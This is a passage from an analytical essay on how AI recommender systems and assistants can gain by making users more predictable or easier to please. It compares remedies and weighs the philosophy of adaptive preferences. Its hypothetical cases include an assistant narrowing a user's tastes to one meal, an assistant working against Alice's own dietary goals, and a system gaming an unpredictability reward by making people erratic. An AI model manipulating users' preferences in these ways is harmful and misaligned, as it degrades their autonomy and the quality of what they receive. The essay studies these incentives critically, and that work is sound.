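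### Rewarding unpredictability

Rewarding a system for keeping people unpredictable would create a new problem, because the easiest way to earn the reward is to make people's choices more random. A viewer who nearly always picks the better of two films would be hardest to predict if he picked each one half the time, so the system would gain by making him pick the worse film more often. It could also earn the reward without changing him, by offering him pairs of films that he likes equally. And it would have a reason to unsettle the preferences of the opera-goer, who knows exactly what she wants.

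Rewarding a system for keeping users unpredictable would not remove its incentive to make them easier to please. A user who is easy to satisfy but acts on whims would be close to ideal for such a system.

Ammann argues that firms will tend to steer people towards more predictable behaviour because they can exploit predictability for profit. The researcher who commented on her post disagreed, arguing that a system might gain by constantly changing someone's values, as long as those values stayed in a region where almost anything the system did would score well. Ammann replied that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with the economic setting in which firms use it.

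### The remedies compared

An asterisk marks a verdict that is an inference from how the remedy works. The other verdicts rest on the works discussed above.

| Remedy | Gain from making people more predictable | Gain from making people easier to please |
|---|---|---|
| Better inference of wishes | Removed, unless the system is paid for accurate forecasts* | Remains for cheaper tastes, rises for keener ones* |
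| Diversity rules | Removed for narrow tastes* | Remains* |
| Quality floors and cost-adjusted rewards | Remains* | Removed for cheaper items, remains for less choosy or keener people* |
| Scoring by initial preferences | No direct credit, but lock-in may make people steadier* | No direct credit |
| Short horizons | Weaker for slow changes* | Weaker for slow changes, remains for immediate influence |
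| Path-specific objectives | Removed for the routes the designer labels | Removed for the routes the designer labels* |
| Influence budget | Limited, but can miss tastes that become steadier around the same average* | Limited |
| Self-set limits | Smaller while the limits last* | Smaller while the limits last* |
| Rewarding unpredictability | Reversed, so people become erratic* | Remains* |

### Which changes to block

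Some people are glad to have become easier to please or predict, so a remedy that blocked every such change would do harm.

Of the two changes, philosophers and economists have written mostly about people becoming easier to please. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what is available without the person choosing the change. Elster asks why society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options has shaped those wants.

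Amartya Sen argued that people who have long lived in poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so measuring their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum gives the example of malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who did not protest until they learned from a government programme that they could expect better. She concludes that we should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, not only by how satisfied they are. A quality floor follows similar reasoning, because it applies whether or not users complain.

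Yet wanting less can be wise. Elster distinguished the fox from someone who deliberately shapes their own desires, as the Stoics recommended. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences of this kind are rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them shows which ones are. If the opera-goer retires on a small pension and teaches herself to love old recordings, she becomes much easier to please, but nobody has wronged her. A system that kept her longing for live opera would not help her.

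Predictability can also be good. We can rely on people who keep their promises because we know what they will do, and someone who uses an app to go to the gym regularly wants to be more predictable. Kanwal and Tran trace back to Aristotle the idea that education should shape desires through habit, and point out that many institutions, from schools to public health campaigns, openly shape people's preferences.

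The mathematics of an objective does not distinguish good preference changes from bad ones. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story about the same model can make the influence seem desirable. Bob's numbers would also fit someone who hates their first piano lesson and later comes to love playing.

Ammann proposes judging a change of values by how it comes about. She considers it illegitimate if the person can't determine it for themselves or correct its course, or if something significantly impedes them from doing so. The opera-goer's change passes this test because she chose her new taste and could give it up. The gym user's change passes if they set the goal and can drop it. In Ammann's own example of a change that fails, she used to enjoy trying new dishes, but an AI assistant narrows her tastes until she always asks for burger and fries, which lets it do its job better. She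 objects that this would undermine her ability to determine her own values and would leave those values poorer.

Ammann's test works better in Alice's case than Bruckner's does. Alice is sincerely content with her new diet, so the change would pass a test based on her own appraisal. It would also pass a rule in *Constructive Alignment* based on whether people endorse what has happened, since that rule uses their preferences at the end. The change fails Ammann's test because Alice had tried to direct her own future and the assistant worked against her.

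The test is difficult to apply in practice, however. Someone who no longer wants to change back won't try, so an observer can't easily tell whether they still could. A record of what the person wanted beforehand helps, like the one Alice's assistant had. Carroll and colleagues suggest also letting people's preferences cover changes in those preferences. Alice could then say in advance which changes she would welcome.

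### How the harms differ

A person who has become more predictable is easier to exploit for anyone who has the forecast. Suppose a viewer values a film at 6 units on some nights and 10 on others, with equal odds. A seller who can't tell which night it is, and who pays nothing to supply the film, will charge 6, because that earns 6 every time while a price of 10 would earn only 5 on average. The viewer gains 2 units on average. If a system steadies her taste so that the film is always worth 8 to her, the seller can charge almost 8 and leave her with almost nothing. She gets the same film and values it as much on average, but she loses about 2 units because the seller knows what she will pay.

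The harm depends on who has the forecast and how they use it. The opera-goer's steadiness would also help a friend choose a film for her. Accurate forecasts seem a poor sign of lost agency unless one also knows how the person became predictable. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an AI system could be said to pre-empt someone's agency, meaning their control over their own goals and actions, once it can predict their choices beyond a certain accuracy, for example 30%. But the opera-goer is fully predictable, and nobody has taken her decisions away.

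Making people easier to please harms them more directly, because it lowers the quality of what they are given. If the viewer comes to value a poor film at 8 units, the service can stop buying good ones. This requires no forecasting, and she has no reason to complain, since she is as satisfied as before. To see that she has lost something, we have to use a standard other than her present satisfaction, such as her earlier wishes or the quality of the film.

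The two harms also need different remedies. A law restricting who may hold or use forecasts about people would protect a predictable person without changing her habits, but it would not help Alice, who needs better food and may have to learn to want it again.
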